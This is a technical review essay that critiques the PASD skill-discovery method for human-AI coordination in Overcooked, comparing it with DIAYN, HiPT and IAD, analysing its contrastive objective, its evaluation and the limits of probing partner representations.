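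Eysenbach and colleagues prove that on an empty grid, two skills earn the maximum skill-discovery reward if one keeps the agent in the top half and the other keeps it in the bottom half. A cook could do the same in a kitchen without touching an onion. A second cook that used its two skills to work well with two kinds of partner could earn the same reward but no more.

They also anticipated part of the problem, noting that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart. So their full objective has two further terms:

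$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)$$

Together, the added terms reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly has to keep well away from the others to stay recognisable. This discourages trivial differences between skills, but it gives the agent no reason to respond to a partner.

Ahmad and colleagues also object to the loss usually used to train the discriminator. They argue that cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is biased towards spurious information. They cite *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning* (Wei, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which studied image classifiers that see each picture once and have to keep learning new classes. Such a classifier may separate aeroplanes from cats by blue sky and green grass, and then struggle when birds and deer arrive with the same backgrounds. This is good evidence that classifiers take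 shortcuts, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy in particular is the cause, and Wei and colleagues keep a cross-entropy term in their own remedy.

### When all the skills become one

PASD's closest predecessor is Hierarchical Population Training (HiPT), a method designed for playing with people (Loo, Gong and Meghjani, 2023, *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*). A high-level policy, the manager, picks a skill, and a low-level policy carries it out for a random 20 to 40 steps. Unlike DIAYN, HiPT trains both levels together on the task, with a varied population of partners.

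Training on the task reward carries the opposite risk to DIAYN's. If one way of playing earns a decent score with most partners, every skill may drift towards it, and the manager is left with nothing to choose between. Ahmad and colleagues call this skill collapse. HiPT tries to prevent it with an "influence reward":

$$r^{\text{inf}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{lo}(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\pi_{lo}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

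The reward measures how far the action probabilities under the chosen skill are from the average over all skills, with each skill weighted by how likely the manager is to pick it. If all skills give the same action probabilities, the reward is zero.

Only the manager receives this influence reward. The low-level policy, which determines what each skill does, trains on the task reward alone. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this leaves HiPT vulnerable to collapse. Their concern is reasonable, because once the skills are identical, the manager earns no influence reward for picking any of them.

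The influence reward does seem to help, though. Loo and colleagues trained HiPT without it and tested both versions in five layouts, with unfamiliar self-play partners and with a model of human play. The version with the reward scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons. In Counter Circuit with self-play partners, it scored 106 points, compared with 55 for the version without the reward. The scores don't measure how distinct the skills were in either version.

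### How PASD works

PASD keeps the two levels. The manager picks one of six skills (five in Forced Coordination), and the low-level policy chooses moves based on the state and the skill. A learned termination function determines when the skill ends and the manager picks again, replacing HiPT's random timing. Training runs 30 kitchens in parallel for 400 steps each, and each kitchen gets a random partner from a pool of 16 policies that differ in style and ability.

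Once the episodes are finished, the method cuts them into short stretches and samples a state from each. A network $\phi$ turns each sampled state into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to length one. The similarity of two states is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Two states form a positive pair if the agent was using the same skill in both, and a negative pair if the skills differed. Ahmad and colleagues describe positive pairs as coming from the same skill with different partners, which is supposed to make the method partner-aware. But their formal definition accepts any pair with the same skill, including pairs from the same episode with the same partner.

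The embedding network trains on a contrastive loss, which pulls positives together and pushes negatives apart. For a state $s$ with positives $P_z$ and negatives $N_z$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|P_z|}\sum_{s^+\in P_z}\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,s^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{s'\in P_z\cup N_z}e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,s')/\tau}}$$

The fraction is one positive's share of the total similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The agent's bonus, the intrinsic reward, is the average of the same fractions without the logarithm:

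$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\frac{1}{|P_z|}\sum_{s^+\in P_z}\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,s^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{s'\in P_z\cup N_z}e^{\mathrm{sim}(s,s')/\tau}}$$

So the agent earns more in states that resemble other states from the same skill and do not resemble states from other skills.

Both levels receive this bonus. The low-level policy gets $r+\lambda r^{\text{int}}$ at each step, where $r$ is the task reward. The manager gets $(1-\lambda)r+\lambda r^{\text{int}}$, averaged over the time the skill was active. The weight $\lambda$ falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.05 over 10 million steps. At the start, the manager is rewarded only for making the skills recognisable, not for soup. In the manager's reward, the task reward has more weight than the bonus after about 5.3 million steps and 95% of the weight by the end.

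### The same ceiling

The case for PASD begins with the ceiling on $I(S;Z)$, so it matters whether the new objective removes it. Ahmad and colleagues justify the contrastive loss with this bound:

$$I(\phi(S);Z)\geq\log|N_z|-\mathcal{L}$$

The left side is again the mutual information between skills and states, now with $\phi$ applied to the states. It also cannot exceed $H(Z)$, which is 2.58 bits for six skills.

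The right-hand side cannot reach even that value. The similarity is divided among the positives, so $\mathcal{L}$ is never less than $\log|P_z|$. If the agent uses all six skills equally, there are about five negatives for every positive, and the bound is at most $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that more negatives would tighten it, but sampling more stretches from the same six skills adds positives in the same proportion as negatives.

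PASD's derivation does contain a quantity without this ceiling. It starts from the information that two states with the same skill, $S$ and $S'$, have in common:

$$I(S;S')=I(S;S'\mid Z)+I(S;S';Z)$$

The part that concerns the skill, $I(S;S';Z)$, cannot exceed $H(Z)$. The remainder, $I(S;S'\mid Z)$, can. (Ahmad and colleagues also write the partner's policy behind the bar, but the loss does not use it.)

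Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, had already made this argument for a single agent, with the same decomposition and nearly the same reward. They explain that the uncapped part encourages the agent to visit more of the state space and makes each skill less sensitive to randomness in the environment.

Both effects are useful in a maze, but not necessarily in Overcooked. Overcooked's rules contain no randomness, so any unpredictability beyond the agent's own random choices comes from the partner. A skill that becomes less sensitive to that unpredictability responds less to the partner. Wider exploration is also not the same as better coordination. Ahmad and colleagues show that $I(S;Z)$ fails to favour the better of two policies, but by "better" they mean the policy that visits a wider range of states with the same partner.

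### A cook who stands in the corner

To see what the bonus can and cannot distinguish, suppose an agent in Coordination Ring has two skills. In one version, skill A sends the cook to the top left corner and skill B to the bottom right, whatever the partner does. In the other, the cook walks clockwise under A and counter-clockwise under B, and the manager picks whichever suits the partner.

Take a state from skill A with two positives and two negatives, and suppose the embedding separates the skills perfectly well in both versions, with similarity 1 for the positives and 0 for the negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, each positive's share is

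$$\frac{e^{1/0.5}}{2e^{1/0.5}+2e^{0}}=\frac{7.39}{16.78}\approx 0.44$$

The bonus is the average of two equal shares, so it is 0.44 as well.

| What the agent does | Positives | Negatives | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to a fixed corner for each skill | 2, similarity 1 | 2, similarity 0 | 0.44 |
| Walks in the direction that suits the partner | 2, similarity 1 | 2, similarity 0 | 0.44 |
| Behaves the same under both skills | 2, similarity 1 | 2, similarity 1 | 0.25 |
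| Uses only one skill | 4, similarity 1 | none | 0.25 |

The bonus discourages collapse, since it drops to 0.25 when the skills look alike or the manager uses only one of them. But an agent that ignores its partner gets the same bonus as the adaptive agent.

In practice, the corner skills might even earn a higher bonus. According to the formulas, $\phi$ takes one sampled state at a time, and a cook standing in its own corner is recognisable in every frame. A cook walking along a corridor faces the way it is going, so most frames reveal its direction, but a cook that has just picked up an onion still faces the dispenser. The two adaptive skills can look the same at that moment, and the bonus then falls towards 0.25.

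Ahmad and colleagues say that PASD keeps skills consistent across similar partners and separates them across different ones. But no term in the loss or the bonus measures how similar two partners are. If the agent uses skill A once with a fast partner and once with a slow one, the two stretches are a positive pair, just as they would be if both partners were fast.

### What the embedding learns from the pairs

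Pairing across partners could even teach the embedding to discard information about the partners. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) analysed contrastive learning on pairs of altered images, such as two copies of a photograph with different colouring. They proved that, under certain conditions, the learned representation keeps what the two copies share and drops what can change between them.

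In PASD, the partner changes between positives. If the manager uses each skill with all kinds of partners, the easiest way to match the pairs is to ignore the partner and encode what the agent is doing. The proof assumes continuous features and a smooth, invertible mapping between features and images, so it doesn't strictly cover a tile-based kitchen, but training should still favor ignoring the partner there.

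The embedding could use the partner's behaviour if the manager already chose skills to suit the partner. For example, if the manager used skill A only with clockwise partners, all of A's positives would have a clockwise partner in common. The bonus gives the manager a slight incentive to do this, because the partner's movements then become an extra clue to the skill. But the agent's own position is a simpler clue and entirely under the agent's control. Once position makes the skills recognisable, using the partner as well adds little to the bonus.

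A contrastive loss also does not generally prevent shortcuts. It is a kind of cross-entropy, and von Kügelgen and colleagues describe it as a form of logistic regression, a standard classification method. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that, in an idealised setting, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or discards a given feature. They also trained 33 networks on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. The networks with lower losses tended to be better at identifying colour but worse at identifying shape and texture. Similarly, PASD could reach a low loss because its embedding has learned which tile the agent stands on.

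Robinson and colleagues also prove that if all the positives and negatives share a feature, the best solution discards it, because it does not help tell them apart. To improve the pairs, a designer could therefore compare only states in which a dish lies on the top counter, and treat two as a positive pair if the partners then walk the same way. The embedding could not use the dish and would need some other sign of the partner's direction. But this requires training with partners who leave a dish and walk in either direction, and such partners would make the shortcut unreliable in ordinary training too.

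### What could still connect skills to partners

PASD's skills may well depend on the partner in practice, even though the bonus does not require it. The method makes two fairly mild assumptions. The first is that joint states vary more than skills, which is plainly true. The second is that an observer who has seen one stretch of a skill learns almost nothing new about which skill it is from a further stretch, whoever the partner was.

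The assumption holds exactly for skills that can be identified from any single state. It is less accurate in the middle of training. If there are two equally likely skills and each stretch independently identifies the right one 80% of the time, a second stretch still adds about 0.18 bits. An error of this size is unlikely to ruin the method. But the corner skills satisfy the assumption perfectly, so satisfying it can't be what makes a skill adaptive.

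Pairing across partners also lets PASD discourage skills that depend on the habits of a single partner. Suppose a skill is recognisable only because one partner always leaves a dish beside the agent. With another partner there is no dish, so the states stop matching and the bonus falls. But if every clockwise partner in the pool leaves a dish, the bonus doesn't discourage relying on the dish, and neither did the task reward.

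The best reason to expect adaptive skills is the task reward, which depends on delivering soup. An agent that stands in a corner delivers none, and an agent that the manager sends clockwise into a partner moving counter-clockwise loses time. The two levels also share a network with memory, so the manager can take the partner's earlier steps into account, even though the formulas show it choosing from the current state alone.

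PASD might therefore help in a more modest way. The bonus would give the agent several distinct ways of playing early in training, and the task reward would then teach the manager which one to use with which partner. That would improve on a method whose skills collapse, but it would not remove the shortcut. In a ring where the dish always accompanies clockwise partners, a manager that uses the dish to pick skills, as a simpler agent uses it to pick moves, earns as much reward as one that remembers how the partner moved.

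The task reward in training also differs from the team's score. In every layout except Forced Coordination, the agent gets 3 points for picking up an onion or putting one in a pot, and it loses 20 points when its partner delivers a soup. Ahmad and colleagues intend these adjustments to encourage the two cooks to take on complementary jobs, and HiPT uses them too. But the penalty cancels the 20 points the team earns for that delivery, so the agent gains more from delivering soups itself than from helping its partner deliver them.

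### Rewarding distinct actions

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), by the same researchers, introduces a companion method, intrinsic action disentanglement (IAD), which drops the pairs and the embedding. IAD uses the same formula as HiPT's influence reward but gives the reward to the low-level policy, while the manager receives only the task reward. This directly addresses collapse, because the policy that decides what the skills do is now rewarded for keeping them different.

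| Method | What earns the extra reward | Who receives it | Where the partner comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | States that reveal the skill | Low-level policy | Nowhere; designed for one agent |
| HiPT | Picking a skill that acts unlike the average | Manager | Task reward and memory |
| PASD | States that resemble others from the same skill | Both levels | Task reward, memory and positive pairs |
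| IAD | Acting unlike the average over skills | Low-level policy | Task reward and memory |

On average, IAD's reward equals $I(A;Z\mid S)$, the information that an action gives about the skill once the state is known. DIAYN's objective subtracts this term. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted states rather than actions to distinguish the skills, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing.

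Their concern also applies in a kitchen, where a cook facing an empty floor tile might stand still under skill A and press "interact", which does nothing there, under skill B. If the manager picks the two skills equally often, IAD's reward is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely skills, although the kitchen looks the same either way. PASD's bonus would take its low value of 0.25 because the states are identical. PASD can reward standing in different corners even if the cook does the same thing in both, whereas IAD rewards only acting differently in the same state. Each reward closes a loophole that the other leaves open, but an agent can earn the maximum of either without responding to its partner.

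Ahmad and colleagues still describe IAD's skills as partner-aware, but for a different reason than PASD's. The training partners are already competent and consistent when training begins, while the agent is not. The researchers argue that the partner therefore causes most of the early changes in the kitchen, so a manager with memory will link its skills to the partner's patterns rather than the agent's own.

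This is partly plausible, because at first a trained partner fills most of the pots and delivers most of the soup. But an untrained agent still moves constantly, so its own position keeps changing. The skills also barely differ at that stage, so the manager gains little by matching them to partners. And the partner's patterns include the objects it leaves behind. If every clockwise partner puts a dish on the top counter, the dish is one of the most regular partner-driven features the manager observes, and it is easier to detect than the partner's last few steps.

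## Do its results show that the shortcut is gone?

PASD scored higher than three rival methods in all five standard Overcooked layouts, but its results don't show that the shortcut is gone. Ahmad and colleagues never changed a spurious feature while keeping the partner the same, or the reverse. They infer from PASD's higher scores that it avoids shortcuts, but those scores have several other possible explanations.

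### Scores with new partners

Ahmad and colleagues compared their method with DIAYN, HiPT and fictitious co-play, which has no skills. They trained all four for 10 million steps with the same 16 partners. For the test, they trained another 16 partners in the same way and used three versions of each, from early, midway and late in its training.

The table gives average scores, with the standard deviation across the three skill levels. The last column shows IAD, which Ahmad and colleagues tested the same way in a separate paper. The two papers give identical scores for the three rivals, so the second is not an independent check on those scores.

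| Layout | Fictitious co-play | DIAYN | HiPT | PASD | IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 137.7 ± 1.0 | 33.8 ± 6.4 | 117.9 ± 4.4 | 165.8 ± 10.0 | 173.0 ± 11.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 1.5 ± 0.7 | 86.2 ± 0.9 | 145.8 ± 9.6 | 140.6 ± 9.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 83.9 ± 5.9 | 22.5 ± 6.3 | 96.0 ± 1.3 | 101.3 ± 8.5 | 115.4 ± 2.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 51.3 ± 5.0 | 1.2 ± 1.0 | 38.1 ± 5.3 | 57.4 ± 2.9 | 60.4 ± 0.4 |
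| Forced Coordination | 36.7 ± 14.4 | 1.3 ± 0.0 | 35.6 ± 13.0 | 46.9 ± 12.3 | 44.3 ± 3.9 |

The researchers also paired each agent with a cloned human, a network trained to imitate how people played with each other in recorded games. PASD again beat all three rivals in every layout, by 6 to 33 points. In Coordination Ring it scored 106, against 79 for fictitious co-play. This is its best result in a layout where the partner's habits matter. However, the result comes from a single kind of simulated partner, and the paper reports no measure of its spread.

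### Where PASD gains most

If PASD did better because it removed shortcuts, its lead over its best rival should be largest in the kitchen layouts where new partners cause the most trouble. In the test with 16 new partners, the lead was largest in Cramped Room (28 points) and Asymmetric Advantages (55 points), the two layouts where Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play. In the other three layouts, the lead was about 5 to 10 points, or a quarter to half of a soup per game, and the standard deviations for PASD and its best rival ranged from 1 to 14 points.

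This comparison isn't exact, because the agents that Gessler and colleagues tested were all fully trained, whereas many of PASD's test partners were not. PASD may just be better at making up for a partner that does little, which an agent can do without inferring the partner's strategy. Separate scores for the three partner skill levels would help test this, but the PASD paper gives only the average and the spread.

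Fictitious co-play's standard deviation of 1.0 in Cramped Room is puzzling, because it means that the agent earned nearly the same with beginners as with fully trained partners. The 20-point penalty for the partner's deliveries might explain this, but the paper doesn't specify whether the reported scores include it. If they do, the partner's deliveries add nothing to the scores, and the partner's skill would matter much less. PASD's large leads would then mostly reflect how much soup its agent delivers by itself.

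The test partners may also have been too similar to expose a shortcut. The IAD paper charts how well the partners in such a pool play with each other. According to the caption, the partners have distinct styles in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit but behave more uniformly in the other three layouts. If nearly all the partners in the ring walk the same way, an agent can do well there without watching them, and we could not tell from its scores whether it relies on a dish.

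### Agents still learning to cook

PASD's comparison also used much less training than similar studies. Loo and colleagues trained HiPT for 1 billion steps, 100 times as many. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which introduced fictitious co-play, also used 1 billion steps. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 3 billion steps per agent for CECP, a method that varies both the partner and the kitchen.

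| Method introduced | Training partners, not counting earlier versions | Training steps | People in the human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASD | 16 | 10 million | 19 |
| HiPT | 16 | 1 billion | 72 |
| Fictitious co-play | 32 | 1 billion | 114 |
| CECP | 6 | 3 billion | 73 |

The difference in training probably matters a lot. In a very similar test in Asymmetric Advantages, Loo and colleagues reported 257 points for fictitious co-play and 267 for HiPT, compared with 91 and 86 in PASD's study. PASD's score of 146 is far below both of Loo and colleagues' results, and in every layout PASD scored lower than fictitious co-play did in their study. The two studies used different partners, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the agents in PASD's study evidently hadn't yet learned to make soup well.

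PASD's rivals also rank differently after longer training. HiPT beat fictitious co-play in all five layouts after a billion steps, but in only one after 10 million. PASD's lead might therefore also change with more training.

PASD also reached high scores sooner with its training partners, according to its training curves, which is another reason to suspect that it simply learns faster. A shortcut works with those partners, so removing it can't explain an advantage there. The best evidence that PASD removes the shortcut would be a smaller drop in score from training partners to new ones, but the paper doesn't report this drop.

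DIAYN's results have a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues attribute its low scores to spurious variations that disrupt skill learning. But it scored 1.5 in Asymmetric Advantages, or about one soup every 13 games. An agent that scores this low lacks basic skill, so its failure doesn't show what happens when a competent agent relies on the wrong feature.

IAD is the most useful comparison, although its purpose was different. Its reward never compares states from games with different partners, yet it scored higher than PASD in three of the five layouts with new agents and in one of the five with the cloned human. Pairing states across partners is the part of PASD meant to make it partner-aware, and an agent can apparently do about as well without it. IAD and PASD both reward the low-level policy for keeping its skills distinct and learn when to end a skill, and HiPT does neither. Either difference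 could explain why they outscored HiPT.

It is also unclear how much the scores would change if the researchers retrained everything. The standard deviations describe differences between partner skill levels, and the researchers don't report how many times they trained each method. When Strouse and colleagues trained fictitious co-play five times, its average score had a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 to 0.5 soups per game, depending on the test partners. PASD's smallest leads are in the same range.

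### Games with people

Ahmad and colleagues recruited 25 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person was to play two 20-minute sessions, one with PASD and one with HiPT, in random order. Six people did not finish both, which left 19. Having each person play with both agents is a good design because differences in skill then affect both agents equally.

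| Layout | HiPT | PASD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80.0 | 118.2 | 48% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.4 | 198.2 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | 46.0 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 62.5 | 56% |
| Forced Coordination | 20.0 | 35.0 | 75% |

The paper reports a gain of 22 to 47%, but its scores give a range of about 30 to 75%, as the last column shows. The error suggests that the researchers did not check the figures carefully, but it is not a sign of exaggeration, because it understates PASD's gain.

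The scores are also hard to reconcile with the number of players. Each soup is worth 20 points, so PASD's average of 118.18 in Cramped Room is about 5.909 soups per game. No whole number of soups divided among 19 games gives that average, but 65 soups in 11 games does. The average of 198.18 in Asymmetric Advantages also fits 11 games. Perhaps only some of the 19 people played each layout, but the paper doesn't say so.

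A more serious problem is that the same scores appear in the IAD paper, which describes a study of a different agent with 30 recruits, 24 of whom were counted in the results. All ten of its average scores, five for HiPT and five for IAD, match those in PASD's paper after rounding to whole numbers. Two separate studies would be very unlikely to agree so closely, and neither paper explains the match. Unless the researchers clear this up, we can't be sure which agent the scores belong to, and the two tables should count as one piece of evidence at most.

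People also never played with fictitious co-play, which Ahmad and colleagues left out to keep the sessions short. Fictitious co-play had beaten HiPT in four of the five layouts with new agents and in all five with the cloned human, so the human study probably compared PASD with the weaker baseline.

Other studies have tested such agents with people more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play with six agents each, and CECP scored significantly higher than the other five. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents from five training runs per method, and the researchers also counted collisions between person and agent per delivery. Collisions are a more direct sign of poor coordination than the score. PASD's study reports no collision counts, player ratings or test of statistical significance.

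### Pictures of the skills

Ahmad and colleagues also recorded 80-second sessions of PASD playing with a human in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. They cut the sessions into stretches during which one skill was active and turned each stretch into an embedding. The embeddings were similar for stretches with the same skill but not for stretches with different skills.

The contrastive loss trains the embeddings to form these clusters. Two skills that send the cook to opposite corners would also produce them. The IAD paper shows similar clusters for an agent that never trained on this loss, so the clusters don't depend on comparing partners.

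Ahmad and colleagues made the same kind of picture for the human player's behaviour, which is more relevant. The person tended to do similar things while PASD used a given skill, and they conclude that the person's behaviour triggers the skill. But people also adjust to the agent, so the skill could be influencing the person's behaviour instead. Or both players could be responding to the same situation in the game. When a soup is ready, for example, the person may fetch a dish while the agent picks the skill it always uses near a full pot.

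In the ring sessions, people coordinated either clockwise or counter-clockwise. The paper doesn't report how often each skill accompanied each direction, which would have been a simple test of whether the skills track the partner.

Shuffling the data, as Tessera and colleagues did in their audit of benchmarks, would make the test stricter. For each choice of skill, the researchers could swap the record of what the partner did just before it with a record from another game, taken at a moment when the kitchen looked the same. If the real records predict the skill better than the swapped ones, the choice of skill is related to the partner's behaviour in a way the scene alone can't explain.

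### Experiments that would settle the question

PASD's paper has no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Loo and colleagues ablated HiPT's influence reward. Zhang and colleagues ablated the part of CECP that predicts the next state, and agents without it scored clearly lower in cross-play. Four versions of PASD would be especially useful to test.

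| Version of PASD | What it would test |
|---|---|
| No bonus for recognisable skills | Whether the bonus helps, or the two-level design is enough |
| Positive pairs from one partner only | Whether comparing different partners matters |
| No memory | Whether the agent uses what the partner did earlier |
| No penalty for the partner's deliveries | Whether the lead depends on this change to the reward |

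Each version would need several training runs, each long enough for the agents to become competent cooks. Such controls are not unusual. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* compares its main agent with one that has no memory, one that trained with a single partner and one that could not influence its partners.

Ablations can show which part of PASD raises the score, but not which feature the agent relies on. The experimenter has to change the feature to find that out. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simple example from the video game CoinRun, where the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

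In the ring kitchen, the dish could serve as a shortcut, as the end of the level did. Suppose PASD trained with partners who leave a dish on the top counter when they walk clockwise, and its manager learned to pick a different skill for each direction. The experimenter could then change either the dish or the partner.

| What the manager relies on | Dish removed, partner still walks clockwise | Dish stays, partner walks counter-clockwise |
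|---|---|---|
| The dish | Changes skill | Keeps the same skill |
| The partner's steps | Keeps the same skill | Changes skill |
| Neither | Keeps the same skill | Keeps the same skill |

Removing the dish also makes the scene less familiar, which might by itself change the manager's choice of skill. As a control, the experimenter could remove an object unrelated to the partner's direction, such as an onion from another counter. If the manager changes skill only when the dish disappears, it is relying on the dish.

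Zhang and colleagues have already made part of this comparison for CECP. They found states that CECP often reached with partners from every stage of training and checked what it did in them. In one, from Coordination Ring, CECP is holding an onion. It usually puts the onion in the nearest pot when its partner is well trained, but with a less trained partner it tends to turn to the upper pot, where the onion completes a soup. The scene is the same, so the difference must come from what the agent remembers of the game. This is only one example, and it concerns the partner's skill level rather than its strategy, but PASD's paper has nothing comparable.

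The full test would train three agents with the dish as a nearly reliable cue: PASD, PASD without the bonus, and a fictitious co-play agent with memory. It would then pair each agent with partners who reverse the link between dish and direction. If the bonus removes the shortcut, PASD should still choose the correct direction with most of these partners, while the other two agents follow the dish. If all three follow the dish equally often, the bonus does not protect against the shortcut.

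## Do partner representations capture intent?

Agents can learn to represent their partners, but researchers have mostly found information about ability in these representations, such as how fast a partner works, rather than intent. An agent may represent its partner's speed exactly and still be unable to predict which way the partner is about to walk.

### Which differences between partners matter

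An agent doesn't need to know everything about its partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, give the example of a driver, who has to know which side of the road other people drive on but not where they are going. They call two partner policies strategically equivalent if the same responses are best for both:

$$\pi^p\sim\hat{\pi}^p\iff \mathrm{BR}(\pi^p)=\mathrm{BR}(\hat{\pi}^p)$$

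Here $\mathrm{BR}(\pi^p)$ is the set of policies that earn the learning agent the most reward with partner $\pi^p$. To maximize its reward, the agent only needs to identify its partner's equivalence class.

In one of their examples, the learning agent picks A or B while its partner picks C, D or E, and both receive the same payoff.

| | Partner picks C | Partner picks D | Partner picks E |
|---|---|---|---|
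| Agent picks A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent picks B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A is the best response to any partner who picks D less than half the time, however that partner divides its other choices between C and E. B is best if the partner picks D more than half the time, and at exactly half, A and B are equally good.

Suppose the agent meets three kinds of partner equally often, and each kind has one choice it always makes. The next table shows how much different pieces of knowledge would help the agent.

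| What the agent knows | Information about the partner | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.67 |
| Whether the partner picks C | 0.92 bits | 0.67 |
| Whether the partner picks D | 0.92 bits | 1 |
| Exactly what the partner picks | 1.58 bits | 1 |

Knowing whether the partner picks C does not help the agent here, although it carries as much information as knowing whether the partner picks D. A representation can therefore have high mutual information with the partner's strategy without improving the agent's play.

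Lauffer and colleagues also computed these classes for small versions of Overcooked. In one kitchen, the cooks have seven steps to make a soup, and the onion must go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. If the cooks can see each other, partners fall into two classes, depending on who fetches which vegetable. If the pot blocks their view, there are six classes, because the agent also needs to know at which of three steps the tomato will go in.

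More surprisingly, they found only one class in Coordination Ring, so an agent there needs no prior knowledge of its partner and can watch what the partner does and respond. The calculation includes only partners who themselves play optimally from any position, which excludes a partner who always walks clockwise, even into another cook. The result therefore need not conflict with the collisions that Carroll and colleagues saw in the ring.

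Under this definition, if a dish left on the top counter is never in the way, a representation should treat clockwise partners who leave one the same as clockwise partners who don't, because both call for the same response. But if only the clockwise partners in training leave dishes, a representation can sort the training partners into the right classes by encoding whether they leave dishes instead of which direction they move.

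### Learning how fast a partner works

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, tests whether agents learn about their partners when trained only on reward. The agents are ordinary recurrent networks, with no partner encoder and no prediction task. They play Overcooked with partners that vary independently in how fast they prepare ingredients and how fast they serve soup. One extra action lets the agent choose which of these jobs its partner works on.

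In training, a partner has to wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions, depending on its speed at the job. In the test, the waits are 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps. Agents that had trained with many partners delivered more soup in the test than agents without memory or agents that had trained with only one partner. They also did better at giving partners the job they were faster at. (These results describe the best of five training runs in each layout.)

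The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal state as input, to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agents' memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. They improved as the agent spent time with its partner, but more for some agents than for others.

| Training partners | Can the agent assign its partner's job? | How well probes recovered the partner's speed |
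|---|---|---|
| Many | Yes | Best |
| One | Yes | In between |
| Many | No | Worst |

An agent that assigns jobs needs to know what its partner is good at, while the partner's speed matters less to an agent that can't assign them. The result broadly fits the analysis by Lauffer and colleagues, since the agent's memory holds more about the partner when that information affects the best response. Making the agent itself faster gave it less reason to model its partner, and it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities.

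The comparison is weakened, though, because the agent that couldn't assign jobs also saw its partner follow a different work pattern, apparently changing jobs only once, halfway through an episode. Until then, the agent would have had no chance to learn the partner's speed at the other job.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained agents in episodes where the partner sometimes changed without warning. They tested the agents in 600-step episodes that began with a partner who was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving. At step 300, they replaced this partner with one who had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change in all three layouts tested. The agents moved the new partner to serving, and their memory came to resemble what it was in episodes spent entirely with that kind of partner.

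This is good evidence that the agents respond to differences in ability. It doesn't show that they would cope with a new strategy, because every partner combined the same two trained networks, one for each job, and only the speeds changed. Most of the test speeds were also within the training range.

### Agents that cannot see their partner

In the third experiment, the agent could no longer see its partner. It observed only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. The partner prepared ingredients, and the researchers controlled its competence by making some of its actions random. The six test partners acted randomly 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100% of the time.

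Agents trained with many such partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. In this setting, an agent could learn about its partner indirectly, for example by noticing whether it got soup from the pot.

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the agents developed internal models of their partners, but simpler explanations could also account for the scores. An agent that sees only its own square and has no memory can hardly keep track of the cooking, so its low score may have little to do with its partner. The agent trained with one partner may have had little practice taking over when the partner failed to do its job. Every test partner was either nearly perfect or nearly useless, so an agent only had to tell two kinds apart.

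These agents had more information than the blind agents in the Prediction Game. Their training partners also differed in ways that affected the reward, so repeating one fixed pattern with all of them would have lowered it.

### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The job assignment experiment may illustrate this problem. The agent that trained with a single partner never had to tell partners apart, yet its memory revealed more about their speed than that of the agent that met many partners but couldn't assign jobs. A kitchen with a fast partner fills with soup sooner, so an agent that only remembers the state of the kitchen will also store clues to the partner's speed.

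*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported the same thing earlier for language networks, which can encode properties of a sentence that their task does not require. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but replacing the activity there did not affect the answer. The reverse happened in the middle layers, where replacing the activity in the same parts changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count.

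Probes can also learn shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that instead detects how common a word is. A probe for partner speed could similarly detect how many soups the team has delivered. In the job-assignment experiment, the probes were tested on new games but with the same 46 partners as in training, so they could have learned to recognise individual partners. A stricter test would use partners left out of the probes' training.

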